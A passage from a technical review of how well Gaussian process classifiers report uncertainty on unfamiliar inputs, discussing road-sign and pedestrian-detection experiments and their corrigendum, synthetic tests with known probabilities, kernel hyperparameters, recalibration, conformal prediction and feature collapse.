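where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations of the new input's noisy latent value with those of the two training inputs, and ρ₁₂ is the correlation between the training inputs themselves. The table compares a squared-exponential kernel with σ² = 100 and ℓ = 5 to its linear counterpart, 100 + 4xx′.

| x | Distance from the origin in length-scales | Squared-exponential | Linear |
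|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

The two classifiers are hard to tell apart within about half a length-scale. Long length-scales are plausible for the road signs, since a flat surface separates the trained classes perfectly and fitting the labels doesn't require a more flexible function. This is an inference, because Grimmett and colleagues did not report the fitted length-scales.

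The position of the unseen signs must also have contributed. A sign that matches neither trained sign well can fall between them, near the boundary, where even a single model is uncertain. On one unseen sign, the linear support vector machine reached an entropy of 0.71 without any averaging. On another, its entropy was only 0.18, while the linear Gaussian process classifier's was 0.59. Averaging presumably had most of its effect on the second sign, although the steepness of the Platt curve may explain some of that gap.

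But in the 2013 version, Grimmett and colleagues ran ten repetitions and found that the kernels did differ, in the direction theory predicts. The columns are the five unseen signs.

| Classifier (2013) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, squared-exponential | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian process, linear | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Support vector machine, squared-exponential | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
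| Support vector machine, linear | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| LogitBoost | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

On signs A, B and E, the linear Gaussian process classifier was more confident than both the Gaussian process classifier and the support vector machine with squared-exponential kernels. Averaging with the wrong kernel therefore did worse than a single model with a better one. On sign E, the squared-exponential Gaussian process classifier had no advantage over the support vector machine with the same kernel, since both were about 96% confident.

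The journal paper gives no reason for the change. The 2013 classifiers were trained on 400 photographs of each sign instead of 200, and more data raise a linear kernel's plateau. But the squashing function also changed, from the logistic to the probit, so the extra data may not be the cause. The same group's earlier experiment suggests that the kernel does matter, which is important context for citing this work as evidence that it hardly does.

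In the 2013 results for the squared-exponential support vector machine, four of the five averages fall between 0.31 and 0.34, and for two of the signs the values hardly varied between photographs. This would be expected if the signs were so far from the training data under its kernel that the score had returned to its fitted offset, which here corresponds to a probability of about 94%. Grimmett and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the estimated probabilities change very gradually far from the boundary. If the offset had been nearer the middle of the Platt curve, this classifier would have appeared suitably uncertain. It also seems that the same sign can be far from the training data under one classifier's kernel and near it under another's, since the length-scale was chosen by cross-validation for the support vector machine and by the marginal likelihood for the Gaussian process.

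### Buildings, ground and everything else

Before the road-sign work, members of the same group had tried a similar test with laser scans. For *Semantic Categorization of Outdoor Scenes with Uncertainty Estimates* (2012), Paul, Triebel and colleagues drove a car with a rotating laser scanner around a science park in Oxfordshire. They divided the scans into surfaces of consistent shape and labelled 1,497 of the surfaces by hand as building, tree, ground, hedge, car or background.

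With all six classes in the training data, a sparse Gaussian process classifier was about as accurate as a support vector machine, even when it kept 300 training points and the support vector machine kept 411. The entropy of its predictions also helped to identify mistakes. When Paul and colleagues accepted only the most certain labels, precision reached 100% for ground, buildings and hedges, but the classifier found only 93% of the ground segments and just over half of the building and hedge segments.

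They then trained both classifiers on only buildings and ground and tested them on the other four classes. The support vector machine assigned most of the trees, hedges, cars and background to one of the two known classes with high certainty, while the Gaussian process classifier gave most of them high entropy. Paul and colleagues saw the same pattern with other choices of training classes, but they published histograms instead of averages, so we cannot compare the size of the effect with the road sign results. Still, the effect is not limited to template features or road signs.

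### Detection, where nothing counts as unseen

A car usually has to detect one kind of object against a background of everything else, and rarely has to choose between two kinds of sign. No class is formally absent from training in detection, but the background is so varied that new examples of it keep turning up. Grimmett and colleagues tested detection of traffic lights in Paris, pedestrians in the Daimler dataset, and cars in KITTI, a set of photographs taken from a car in a German city. They deliberately kept the training sets small, because larger ones would have made the rare, serious mistakes they wanted to see even rarer.

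| | Traffic lights | Pedestrians | Cars (KITTI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images, object / background | 250 / 500 | 250 / 500 | 200 / 500 |
| Test images, object / background | 1,000 / 2,500 | 8,000 / 16,000 | 2,000 / 5,000 |
| F1, Gaussian process variants | 0.94–0.95 | 0.91 | 0.76–0.79 |
| F1, support vector machines | 0.94–0.96 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.76–0.79 |
| F1, LogitBoost | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
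| F1, random forest | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The Gaussian process classifiers and the support vector machines had nearly the same F1 scores. To compare their uncertainty, Grimmett and colleagues counted how many correct and incorrect predictions fell below each level of normalised entropy. The Gaussian process classifiers were generally less confident than the support vector machines and LogitBoost, so they made fewer confident mistakes but were also less sure of many correct answers. A robot could hand the uncertain cases to a person or look again from another angle.

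The random forest's probabilities were seldom far from 50%, so it was uncertain about its correct answers as well as its mistakes. A measure based only on mistakes would rank it as the best classifier in the study. Grimmett and colleagues conceded that the forest might be introspective but said it was certainly less useful.

The researchers were surprised that the IVM often did slightly better than the full squared-exponential classifier, because the IVM discards most of its data. They suspected that the IVM software found better kernel settings. Discarding data can also make a classifier less confident, which may explain part of the advantage.

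### What the probabilities do to decisions

The expected-loss rule from the self-driving car example amounts to a threshold on the probability p that an object is in the way. If correct actions cost nothing, a needless stop has a loss of 1 and driving on into an object has a loss of R, the robot should drive on only when

p < 1 / (1 + R).

The threshold is 50% with R = 1, 25% with R = 3, and about 0.1% with R = 1,000. Grimmett and colleagues argue that designers should set the losses and use this rule to calculate the threshold, because it is usually easier to say how bad a collision is than to choose a probability. The rule works only if the probabilities are reliable. If a classifier puts the probability that a pedestrian is a pedestrian at one in a million, the car drives on for any R up to about a million.

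They applied the rule to all three detection tasks, raised R from 1 to 10,000,000, and added up each classifier's losses over the test images. As a baseline, a robot that always stopped would lose 1 for every background image, or 2,500 in total on the traffic lights, however large R became. At R = 100,000, missing a single object adds a loss forty times as large as that total.

In the original results, the support vector machines' total losses rose steeply with R because they had missed some objects with extreme confidence. In the paper's opening chart, the linear support vector machine made 44 catastrophic decisions, the squared-exponential one made 17, and LogitBoost made 10, while the Gaussian process classifiers and the random forest made none. Grimmett and colleagues concluded that classifiers that average over models make better decisions and would cause fewer catastrophic accidents.

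### The corrigendum

That conclusion rested partly on a flaw in the calibration. In a corrigendum to the journal paper, Grimmett and colleagues explain that bounds in the optimisation had kept the support vector machines from giving any probability between 0.0025 and a value below one in a million. Some predictions that belonged in this range received probabilities below it.

If a pedestrian should have received a probability of 0.002, the car should stop at R = 10,000, where the threshold is about 0.0001. But if the blind spot turned 0.002 into less than 0.000001, the car would drive on and incur a loss of 10,000. The threshold is 0.0025 at R = 399 and one in a million at an R of about a million. Between those two values of R, increasing the penalty hardly changed what the support vector machines did. The corrigendum attributes the flat sections of the original charts in this range to the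 blind spot.

With the blind spot removed and ten runs for each classifier, the contrast shrank. On traffic lights, the linear support vector machine improved but still had a higher loss than every classifier except LogitBoost. On pedestrians, both support vector machines still made bad decisions, though less catastrophic than before. On KITTI, the linear support vector machine remained bad, and the extra runs showed that the linear Gaussian process classifier also made catastrophic decisions. This is consistent with the high confidence that linear kernels can reach, but nobody has shown that the missed cars were unlike the training data.

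The corrigendum also introduces two artificial classifiers for comparison, each wrong a quarter of the time. One is equally likely to be wrong at every level of confidence, and the other makes all its mistakes when its probability is near 50%. The second did not lose more than the first at any value of R, so a strong enough correlation between confidence and correctness does improve decisions. None of the real classifiers matched the better artificial one. Grimmett and colleagues concluded that the Gaussian process classifiers were slightly more introspective than the support vector machines, but the differences did not consistently affect decisions.

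In the abstract of their journal paper, Grimmett and colleagues still make the stronger claim that better introspection leads to improved decision making.

### Weighing the two results

The correction barely changes the road-sign results. Moving a probability from 0.0025 to zero lowers the normalised entropy by only 0.025, while the support vector machines' average entropies on the unseen signs ranged from 0.18 to 0.71. The correction also doesn't affect the finding that, on all three detection tasks, the averaging classifiers made their mistakes with probabilities closer to 50%. The 2016 data still show that Gaussian process classifiers were more uncertain about unfamiliar signs than the competing classifiers that keep a single model.

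Whether a robot would have acted differently depends on R. The average entropies on the unseen signs correspond to probabilities of 80% for the Gaussian process classifiers, roughly 90% for the support vector machines and 99.8% for LogitBoost. If the favoured answer is "clear", the robot drives on only when R is below 4 with the Gaussian process classifiers, about 9 with the support vector machines and about 500 with LogitBoost. At R = 50, the value in the trailer example, it would drive on only with LogitBoost. So for a typical unseen sign, replacing LogitBoost with a Gaussian process classifier changes the decision over a wide range of R, while replacing a calibrated support vector machine changes it only over a narrow one. The range can be wider for individual signs. The linear support vector machine's lowest average entropy corresponds to a probability of 97%, at which the robot would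 drive on for R up to about 36, compared with about 6 for the linear Gaussian process classifier.

The decision experiment requires probabilities too extreme to estimate from the data. With R at 10 million, the robot may drive on only if the probability of an object is below one in ten million. No classifier trained on 750 images can learn such a probability from observed frequencies, and 24,000 test images cannot confirm it. The value depends instead on the tail of the curve that the model uses to turn latent values into probabilities. A latent value of −5.2 gives one in ten million under the probit, while the logistic needs −16.1. The artefact in the support vector machines was a fault in this kind of tail. No real classifier avoided catastrophic decisions on all three tasks, which is a serious reason to distrust extreme probabilities but weaker evidence about whether moderate ones are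 informative.

The comparison with the rivals was also somewhat uneven. LogitBoost used its built-in curve, without the held-out correction that the support vector machines received. Grimmett and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, which found that such corrections work well on poorly calibrated classifiers. A corrected LogitBoost would probably have been less extreme, but it might still have been confident about the unseen signs, because the correction would have been fitted only to familiar ones.

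### Tests by other groups

Soon after the first Oxford paper, Blair, Thompson and Robertson (2014) took up the comparison in *Introspective Classification for Pedestrian Detection*. They used pedestrian photographs from INRIA, a standard data set, with 5,120 features for each image window. The main alternative they tested was AdaBoost, a close relative of LogitBoost that was then among the best methods for finding pedestrians. They scored probabilities by mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.5.

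| Classifier | Pedestrians found | False alarms | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost, fixed curve | 543 | 326 | 0.797 |
| AdaBoost, Platt scaling | 527 | 93 | 0.331 |
| Gaussian process, squared-exponential | 529 | 1,030 | 0.595 |
| Gaussian process, linear | 500 | 4,792 | 0.978 |
| LogitBoost, fixed curve | 541 | 341 | 0.813 |

Platt scaling alone cut AdaBoost's squared error by more than half, to well below that of both Gaussian process classifiers. The squared-exponential classifier beat AdaBoost and LogitBoost with their fixed curves, which agrees with the Oxford results, but the linear one did worse than either. Squared error penalizes the Gaussian process classifiers heavily if, as seems likely, it covers each classifier's own detections, because they raised so many false alarms. When Blair and colleagues plotted predicted probabilities against observed frequencies for all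 image windows, the squared-exponential classifier and Platt-scaled AdaBoost were about equally reliable.

They also tried a combination in which AdaBoost proposed the windows and the squared-exponential Gaussian process classifier assigned the probabilities. It scored 0.410, better than the Gaussian process alone but worse than AdaBoost with Platt scaling. Detection took 0.058 seconds with AdaBoost and 142 seconds with the squared-exponential Gaussian process, though this comparison is rough because the programs were in different languages.

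A year later, a Toronto group working with one of the Oxford researchers chose a Gaussian process classifier for its introspective qualities. In *Learning to assess terrain from human demonstration using an introspective Gaussian-process classifier*, Berczi, Posner and Barfoot (2015) had an operator briefly drive a robot over ground that it could and could not cross, and the robot then judged new terrain. They report better accuracy and better uncertainty estimates than current methods. The Oxford researchers count this as confirmation in their journal paper. But Berczi and colleagues also gave the robot a richer description of the terrain, so the improvement may not be due to the classifier alone.

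Neither group repeated the unseen-sign test. Blair and colleagues detected pedestrians against a background, and the terrain robot sorted ground into two known classes. Their results concern calibration on the kinds of input the classifiers were trained on, where Platt scaling can be fitted to similar examples. The evidence here on classes absent from training still comes from one group, which used two trained signs and five unseen ones, as well as laser scans of a science park.

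## When is the reported uncertainty wrong far from the data?

The road-sign tests could show whether a classifier was uncertain, but not whether it was uncertain by the right amount, because nobody knows the true class probabilities for a photograph. Grefsrud and colleagues generated their data from a formula, so they could compare each prediction with the true probability, even far beyond the training data.

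### A test with known probabilities

Each input is a point on a plane, and its class probabilities depend only on its distance from the centre. Within each class, this radius follows a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail. In data set A, one class has shape 5 and scale 2, and the other has shape 3 and scale 6, so their average radii are 10 and 18. In data set B, both classes have shape 3, with scales of 2 and 4. The two classes are equally common and overlap so much that even classifying by the true probabilities would be right only about 74% of the time.

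Grefsrud and colleagues trained six methods on 250 to 10,000 points. Four used ReLU networks: an ensemble of 20 networks, a second ensemble whose members are biased towards different classes, a network that switches off random units to vary its predictions (Monte Carlo dropout), and a network that outputs a distribution over the class probabilities (evidential deep learning). The fifth was a Gaussian process classifier with a squared-exponential kernel. The sixth was a Dirichlet process mixture, which models how the inputs are distributed as well as their labels.

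All six were reasonably well calibrated where most of the data lie and improved with more training data. Grefsrud and colleagues then tested them on 130 points at radii from 80 to 120 and another 130 at radii from 700 to 1,000. In data set A, only about one point in 12,000 has a radius above 80, so even the nearer test points start near the edge of the training data. The table gives the predicted probability of the more spread-out class at these points and the class-probability spread.

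| Method | Distant probability | Distant spread |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | about 1 | about 0, with one noisy exception |
| Ensemble with opposing biases | about 1 | about 0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | about 1 | about 0 |
| Evidential deep learning | noisy around 0.9 on A, about 1 on B | about 0, except at radii of 80 to 120 on A |
| Gaussian process | about 0.5 | high |
| Dirichlet process mixture | 0.5, drifting towards 1 with more data | high |

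Far from the training data, only the Gaussian process combined a probability near 50% with a high spread for every training set size. Grefsrud and colleagues also tried many other settings for the networks, but most of those that gave less extreme predictions far from the data fitted the ordinary data badly. Replacing the ReLU with a bounded activation function lowered the probability far from the data to about 0.8 and sometimes raised the spread.

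### Caution is not calibration

The true probability at these distant points is not 50%. It follows from the two gamma densities, and for data set A it looks like this:

| Radius | True probability of the more spread-out class | Share of points farther out | Log loss of the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 60% | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 19% | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 6% | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.999 | 2% | 0.01 |
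| 80 | above 0.9999999 | 0.008% | about 0 |

A prediction of 50% has a log loss of 0.69 at any radius. That is close to the best possible score at a radius of 10, but at 80 a confident prediction would have avoided this large loss. So the networks were right about the distant points, where the Gaussian process was badly calibrated. Grefsrud and colleagues found that its calibration scores got worse in the tails. Scores for the whole test set barely show this because only 6% of the points lie beyond a radius of 30. Predicting 50% for all of them would add at most 0.04 to the average log loss.

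However, the networks got the tail right because ReLU networks tend towards certainty in some class far from any data, and here that class happened to be the correct one. In another experiment, Grefsrud and colleagues gave both classes the same distribution, so the true probability was 50% everywhere. Far from the data, the predictions of both ensembles and of the dropout network varied greatly with the network's settings and with the direction from the centre.

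The Beta model from the first section shows that, in general, no method can be both cautious and calibrated in the tail. After a single label of class 1, the unbiased estimate of that class's probability is 1, while a flat prior gives 2/3. If the true frequency is 95%, the flat-prior estimate after one label averages 0.95 × 2/3 + 0.05 × 1/3 = 65%, so it is biased low by 30 percentage points. The unbiased estimate averages 95%, but any single estimate is either 0 or 1. The next label contradicts it in 9.5% of cases, which makes the log loss infinite.

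With 100 labels the conflict almost disappears, because the flat-prior estimate then averages 94%. The conflict is greatest with no labels, because a method that always starts from 50% cannot match a true frequency of 95% in one problem and 5% in another. Grefsrud and colleagues add that judging a classifier by observed frequencies amounts to assuming the prior that produces the unbiased estimate, so calibration tests favour the estimate that is least cautious when data are scarce.

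Users of a Gaussian process classifier therefore have to read a 50% prediction far from the data as "no evidence", not as a forecast that half of such inputs belong to each class. This reading works for the self-driving car, which stops at 50%, but is less useful to a scientist who wants to count how many objects in a sparsely sampled region belong to each class.

### A signal variance that shrinks

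If 50% can mean "no evidence", we need a way to tell it from a well-supported 50%. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, a 2025 textbook, gives the usual rule that a large error bar on the latent function marks a prediction based on little data, and a probability near one half marks objects for which the classes overlap. But far from the training data, the size of that error bar depends only on the signal variance, which is fitted to the training labels.

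With the probit squashing function we can calculate the effect exactly. Far from the data the latent value f has mean 0 and variance s². The square of Φ(f) is the probability that two independent standard normal variables both fall below f. Averaged over f, this is the probability that two correlated Gaussian variables are both positive, 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), with ρ = s²/(1 + s²). Subtracting the squared mean, 1/4, leaves the variance, so

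class-probability spread = √(arcsin(s²/(1 + s²)) / (2π)).

| Signal variance s² | Predictive probability | Class-probability spread | Central 95% of class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.477 | practically 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.025 to 0.975 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.42 to 0.58 |

A signal variance of 1 makes every class probability equally plausible, as under the flat Beta prior. With a signal variance of 0.01, the spread in a region without data matches that of the Beta model after about 156 labels split evenly between the classes. The predictive probability is 0.5 in every row, so the normalised entropy is 1 throughout. With the smaller variance, all the measures look alike for a region without data and for one where the classifier has good evidence that the classes are equally likely.

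Grefsrud and colleagues saw both a mild and an extreme version of this. They started the kernel at a length-scale of 8 and an output variance of 2, and the software then optimised both. These are some of the fitted values:

| Training points | Length-scale, A | Output setting, A | Length-scale, B | Output setting, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5.45 | 1.97 | 8.65 | 1.87 |
| 500 | 8.97 | 1.47 | 9.43 | 1.84 |
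| 2,000 | 7.58 | 1.34 | 5.94 | 1.71 |
| 10,000 | 7.21 | 1.09 | 6.57 | 1.63 |

The text calls the output setting a variance, but its symbol, σ, suggests a standard deviation. Either way, the setting fell as training data was added, especially on A, and the spread far from the data fell with it. For the logistic function used, the fitted values on A imply that this spread dropped from 0.26 to 0.21 if the setting is a variance, or from 0.31 to 0.22 if it is a standard deviation. The extra training data all came from outside radii of 700 to 1,000, but it still made the classifier less uncertain there.

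The smaller variance suits most of the data, where the classes overlap and the true log-odds are modest, but it is too small for the tail. At a radius of 80 in data set A, the true log-odds are about 18.5, which is about 17 prior standard deviations from zero under the setting fitted to 10,000 points. The spread is therefore wrong as well as the probability, because it is too narrow to cover the true value.

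When both classes had the same distribution, the fitted signal variance quickly approached zero as data were added. The spread was close to zero everywhere, while the probability stayed close to 50%. This happens because the marginal likelihood tends to favour a smaller signal variance when the labels are random. Atiya, Fayed and Abdel-Gawad (2013), in *A New Monte Carlo Based Algorithm for the Gaussian Process Classification Problem*, showed that with the probit, the marginal likelihood equals the probability that a set of correlated Gaussian variables, one per label, are all positive. Take two neighbouring points whose latent values are almost perfectly correlated. With a signal variance of 1, the marginal likelihood is 1/3 if their labels agree and 1/6 if they differ. With a signal variance of 0, it is 1/4 in both cases. Coin-flip labels agree half the time, so the average log marginal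 likelihood per pair is −1.45 with a variance of 1 and −1.39 with a variance of 0, and this difference adds up over many pairs.

For these data, a probability of 0.5 is correct even at a radius of 1,000, but no amount of data from near the centre could have established that. Far from the centre, the Dirichlet process mixture appropriately gave a probability of about 0.5 with a spread close to 0.29, the value for a flat prior. Evidential deep learning failed in the same way as the Gaussian process, giving a probability of 0.5 with a spread near zero.

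How much this matters depends on how the system uses its uncertainty. A car that acts on the predictive probability will still stop, but a system that collects more data where the spread is large will never sample the unexplored region.

Some software reports a quantity that cannot distinguish missing data from overlapping classes, even when the signal variance is well chosen. Cooper and colleagues calculate a predictive variance by adding the variance of the class probability p to the average of p(1 − p), both taken over the plausible values of p. The sum is always m(1 − m), where m is the mean of p, so it contains no more information than the predictive probability itself. Only the first term separates missing data from overlapping classes.

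A simple precaution is to fix the signal variance, or at least keep it above some minimum. When all labels are at a single input, a probit classifier with a signal variance of 1 matches the flat Beta model exactly. After 1,000 evenly split labels, its spread is 0.016 at that input and remains 0.289 far away. The drawback is underconfidence when the classes are cleanly separated, which is why Cooper and colleagues prefer larger values for noise-free simulations. The right value depends on how extreme one expects class probabilities to be in unsampled regions, and one cannot determine that from labels elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues fixed the signal variance at 1 and acknowledge that they did not test how much this choice matters.

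### A length-scale that is too long

A classifier with a long length-scale stays confident in regions without data. Suppose the latent value at the edge of the training data is known almost exactly to be 5, and the signal variance is 25. With a probit link, the probability of class 1 beyond the edge depends on the fitted length-scale as follows.

| Distance beyond the edge | Length-scale 1 | Length-scale 3 | Length-scale 10 |
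|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

If class 1 means a clear road and a collision is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the car drives on until it is 0.41 length-scales beyond the edge of the training data. If the length-scale is ten times too long, the car drives ten times as far past the edge as it should. The predicted probability still returns to 50% eventually, so a test with extremely distant inputs would not reveal the problem.

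The marginal likelihood can pick a length-scale that is too long, particularly when there are few data. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) explains that short and long length-scales may then both fit the data, so the marginal likelihood falls slowly from its maximum and the true length-scale may be much shorter than the fitted one. The fitted length-scale can also be unstable, as on data set A above, where it rose by 65% when the number of points went from 250 to 500.

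Class labels make this worse because they reveal little about the latent function. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) fitted Gaussian process classifiers with several length-scales to a problem whose true function has no single length-scale. The marginal likelihood was highest at a length-scale of 0.05, although even that value was imperfect. But the marginal likelihoods were all of roughly the same order, because any of the models could have produced similar binary labels. The paper warns that such a mismatch would probably be much harder to detect in practice.

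Accuracy does not reliably reveal poor calibration either. When Zheng and colleagues raised the length-scale from 49, about the median distance between their training points, to 200, accuracy on cancer images stayed at 92.3%, but the expected calibration error rose from 0.050 to 0.072. They ran this comparison without a change of hospital, so it probably understates how much a long length-scale can harm calibration under shift.

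Modellers restrict the length-scale to guard against different errors. *Classification of Computer Models with Labelled Outputs* (2020) uses a prior that keeps length-scales away from zero, because a latent function that bends too quickly may change sign between two training points of the same class. That prior is sensible between training points, but beyond them it tends to make predictions less cautious. *GP-Adapter* (2026) fits a separate Gaussian process to a handful of examples from each class, rejects any length-scale whose log marginal likelihood exceeds a cap, and takes the best of the rest. The cap guards against an implausibly good fit to a few examples, but it does not ensure that the chosen length-scale is right for unfamiliar inputs.

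### Where the probability comes to rest

Reversion to 50% also assumes a prior mean of zero. If the latent function has a constant prior mean m and signal variance s², the probability far from the data under the probit is Φ(m/√(1 + s²)). With m = 2, this is 58% for a signal variance of 100, 92% for 1 and 98% for 0.01. A shrinking signal variance is therefore more dangerous when the prior mean is not zero, because it makes the distant prediction confident as well as narrowing its spread.

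Modellers usually choose such a mean because the classes are unbalanced. Suppose 99% of a pedestrian detector's training images show background, and the modeller fits a constant mean that reproduces this share. The model then assigns a 99% probability of background to any image far enough from the training data. With the losses used above, the car drives on whenever that probability exceeds 98%, so it would hit the unfamiliar object. With a zero mean and a decaying kernel, the car would stop, however unbalanced the training labels were.

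Without other evidence, the 99% is a reasonable guess only if unfamiliar inputs have the same mix of classes as the training set, and the training mix is often an accident of how people collected the data. In the black-hole simulations that Cooper and colleagues studied, about one in ten thousand pairs of stars ends as a pair of black holes. The simulation team used a sampling method that raised this share to about 27% to get enough examples to learn from. A constant fitted to those labels would reflect the inflated share.

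### Averaging over kernel settings

An optimiser commits to a single length-scale and signal variance even when many others fit nearly as well. The obvious Bayesian remedy is to average over them too. Filippone and Girolami (2013), in *Pseudo-Marginal Bayesian Inference for Gaussian Processes*, found a practical way to do this for classifiers. Their sampler works as follows:

1. Propose new kernel settings close to the current ones.
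2. Run expectation propagation or the Laplace approximation, and use its Gaussian to draw a few sets of latent values.
3. Weight those draws to correct for the error in the Gaussian, which gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the marginal likelihood.
4. Accept or reject the proposal by comparing this estimate, multiplied by the prior, with the one for the current settings.

The samples follow the exact posterior distribution of the settings, despite the noise in each estimate. Predictions then average over all the sampled settings.

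Filippone and Girolami compared averaging over settings with optimising them, using five small data sets and 40 training sets of each size. They let each classifier abstain on the test inputs whose probabilities were closest to 50%, and measured its accuracy on the rest as it abstained more often. The classifiers that averaged over settings generally did better than the one that optimised them. A support vector machine with fitted probabilities did worst, because it was more often confident in a wrong answer.

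The test inputs came from the same data sets as the training inputs, so the experiment does not show how averaging performs under distribution shift. The length-scale table gives a rough idea of its effect far from the data. If the labels make length-scales of 1 and 10 equally plausible, the averaged probability at a distance of 5 is 73%, compared with 96% with the longer one alone. If the labels make the longer one much more plausible, the average stays close to 96%. Averaging accounts for uncertainty about which settings fit the region covered by the training data, but it still assumes that the same settings apply outside that region.

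The signal variance has the same limitation. If every label is a coin flip, the posterior over the variance should also concentrate near zero as data accumulate, only more slowly than the optimum does. At the other extreme, large variances all fit the labels almost equally well, so the result depends on the prior. Nobody seems to have repeated the identical-classes experiment with averaged settings, though it would take little compute.

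### Recalibration

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and corrects its output using held-out data. *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (2023) does this for regression. It starts from the premise that Bayesian error bars are in practice either too narrow or too wide, and uses held-out data to adjust the kernel settings that determine them. For classifiers, Platt scaling corrects the predicted probabilities.

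Held-out data can correct predictions far from the training data only if they include inputs from that region. In data set A, a held-out set of 5,000 points would contain about 300 with a radius above 30, enough to learn that nearly all of them belong to one class, but probably none above 80. Platt scaling also gives the same probability to all inputs with the same score, so it cannot raise the probability for distant inputs from 50% to 100% without doing the same for inputs near the class boundary.

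The spread of the class probability is even harder to check, because an input usually comes with only one label, and the chance of that label depends only on the average probability. Two independent labels for the same input would tell us more, because they agree half the time if the class probability is known to be 50%, but two thirds of the time if it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. *Experts Don't Cheat* builds on this idea by training models to predict pairs of labels. This helps where people can label the same kind of input twice, so it doesn't help with inputs nobody has seen yet.

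### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the probability with a set of labels and a guarantee about how often the set contains the true one. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, explain that it can be added to any prediction method, and a simple version for a classifier needs only some held-out examples. If there are 99 examples and we want the set to contain the true label 90% of the time, we score each example as one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its true label, then take the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than that.

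The guarantee holds even if the kernel is wrong or the probabilities are miscalibrated, but it requires the new input to come from the same distribution as the held-out examples (strictly, the examples must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information). Methods designed for Gaussian processes make the same assumption. *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) states it in its coverage theorem, and *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) assumes that the new point is an independent draw from the distribution that produced the data. Both papers concern regression.

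A distant input breaks this assumption, and its set can then include both labels or neither. If the 90th score is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. An input at 50% gets both labels, so its set always contains the right one. If the classifier is more accurate and the 90th score is 0.4, a label needs a probability of at least 60%. The same input then gets an empty set, which is always wrong, although an engineer could treat it as a warning. The 90% guarantee holds in neither case, because it is an average over familiar inputs.

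Online versions can relax the assumption if the true outcomes keep arriving. *Online scalable Gaussian processes with conformal prediction for guaranteed coverage* (2024) adds a conformal step to restore consistent coverage, which a Gaussian process's own prediction sets lose when the data do not match the model. This suits a forecaster who learns the outcome every day, but not a car approaching an object it has never seen, because the car has to react before the first true outcome is available.

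Grefsrud and colleagues suspect that no method trained only to learn how labels depend on inputs will reliably report how common an input is. They suggest handling that question separately with density estimation or anomaly detection, which address it directly. A separate detector would still need its own definition of what counts as unusual, but it would not depend on a signal variance that the class labels had driven to zero.

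## Does a Gaussian process on neural-network features stay calibrated under shift?

A Gaussian process classifier with a decaying kernel becomes less confident on inputs far from its training data. For images and text, practitioners usually pass the input through a neural network first and apply the kernel to the network's internal numbers, called features. Distance is then measured between features, so whether the classifier becomes less confident on unfamiliar inputs depends on whether the network gives them features far from those of familiar inputs.

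### From pixels to features

Distance between pixel values is a poor guide to how similar two images are. If a 1,000-pixel image consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1), shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by 1, a distance of √1000, or about 32. Making the whole image grey changes every pixel by only 0.5, a distance of about 16. A squared-exponential kernel on the pixels would therefore give the original a higher similarity to the blank grey image than to the shifted copy.

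A network trained on many images can learn features that hardly change under such a shift. Zheng and colleagues classify tissue images as tumour or normal. They say that kernels on raw pixels are uninformative because the pixel space has so many dimensions, so they use Phikon, a network that other researchers trained on about 40 million tissue images. Phikon turns each image into 768 numbers, which they compress to 512 before applying a squared-exponential kernel.

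The kernel becomes k(h(x), h(x′)), where h(x) denotes the features of input x. One can keep the network fixed and fit only the Gaussian process, as Zheng and colleagues do, or train both together (deep kernel learning).

### Feature collapse

A network may also give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, which is called feature collapse. If h(x*) = h(x) for an unfamiliar input x* and a training input x, then x* and x have the same covariance with every other input. The Gaussian process therefore gives them the same latent mean, latent variance and predictive probability, whatever its kernel, length-scale or inference method.

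Suppose the training points of one class lie near (1, 0) and those of the other near (−1, 0). The first coordinate separates the classes, so a network can drop the second. The point (1, 100) then has the same feature as (1, 0), so the classifier is as confident about it as about a training point.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows a trained network doing much the same in a small experiment. The training data formed two clusters in a plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the plane almost onto a single line, and a point from a region with no training data landed on top of one of the classes.

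They argue that deep kernel learning actively encourages this. For regression, the log marginal likelihood is

−½ yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ ln|C| − (n/2) ln 2π,

where y holds the n targets and C is their covariance matrix, including noise. The first term measures how well the model fits the data, and the second penalises complexity. If the overall scale of C is free, its best value always makes the first term equal to −n/2. Any further improvement has to come from a smaller determinant |C|, and one way to shrink it is to make the features of different training inputs more alike.

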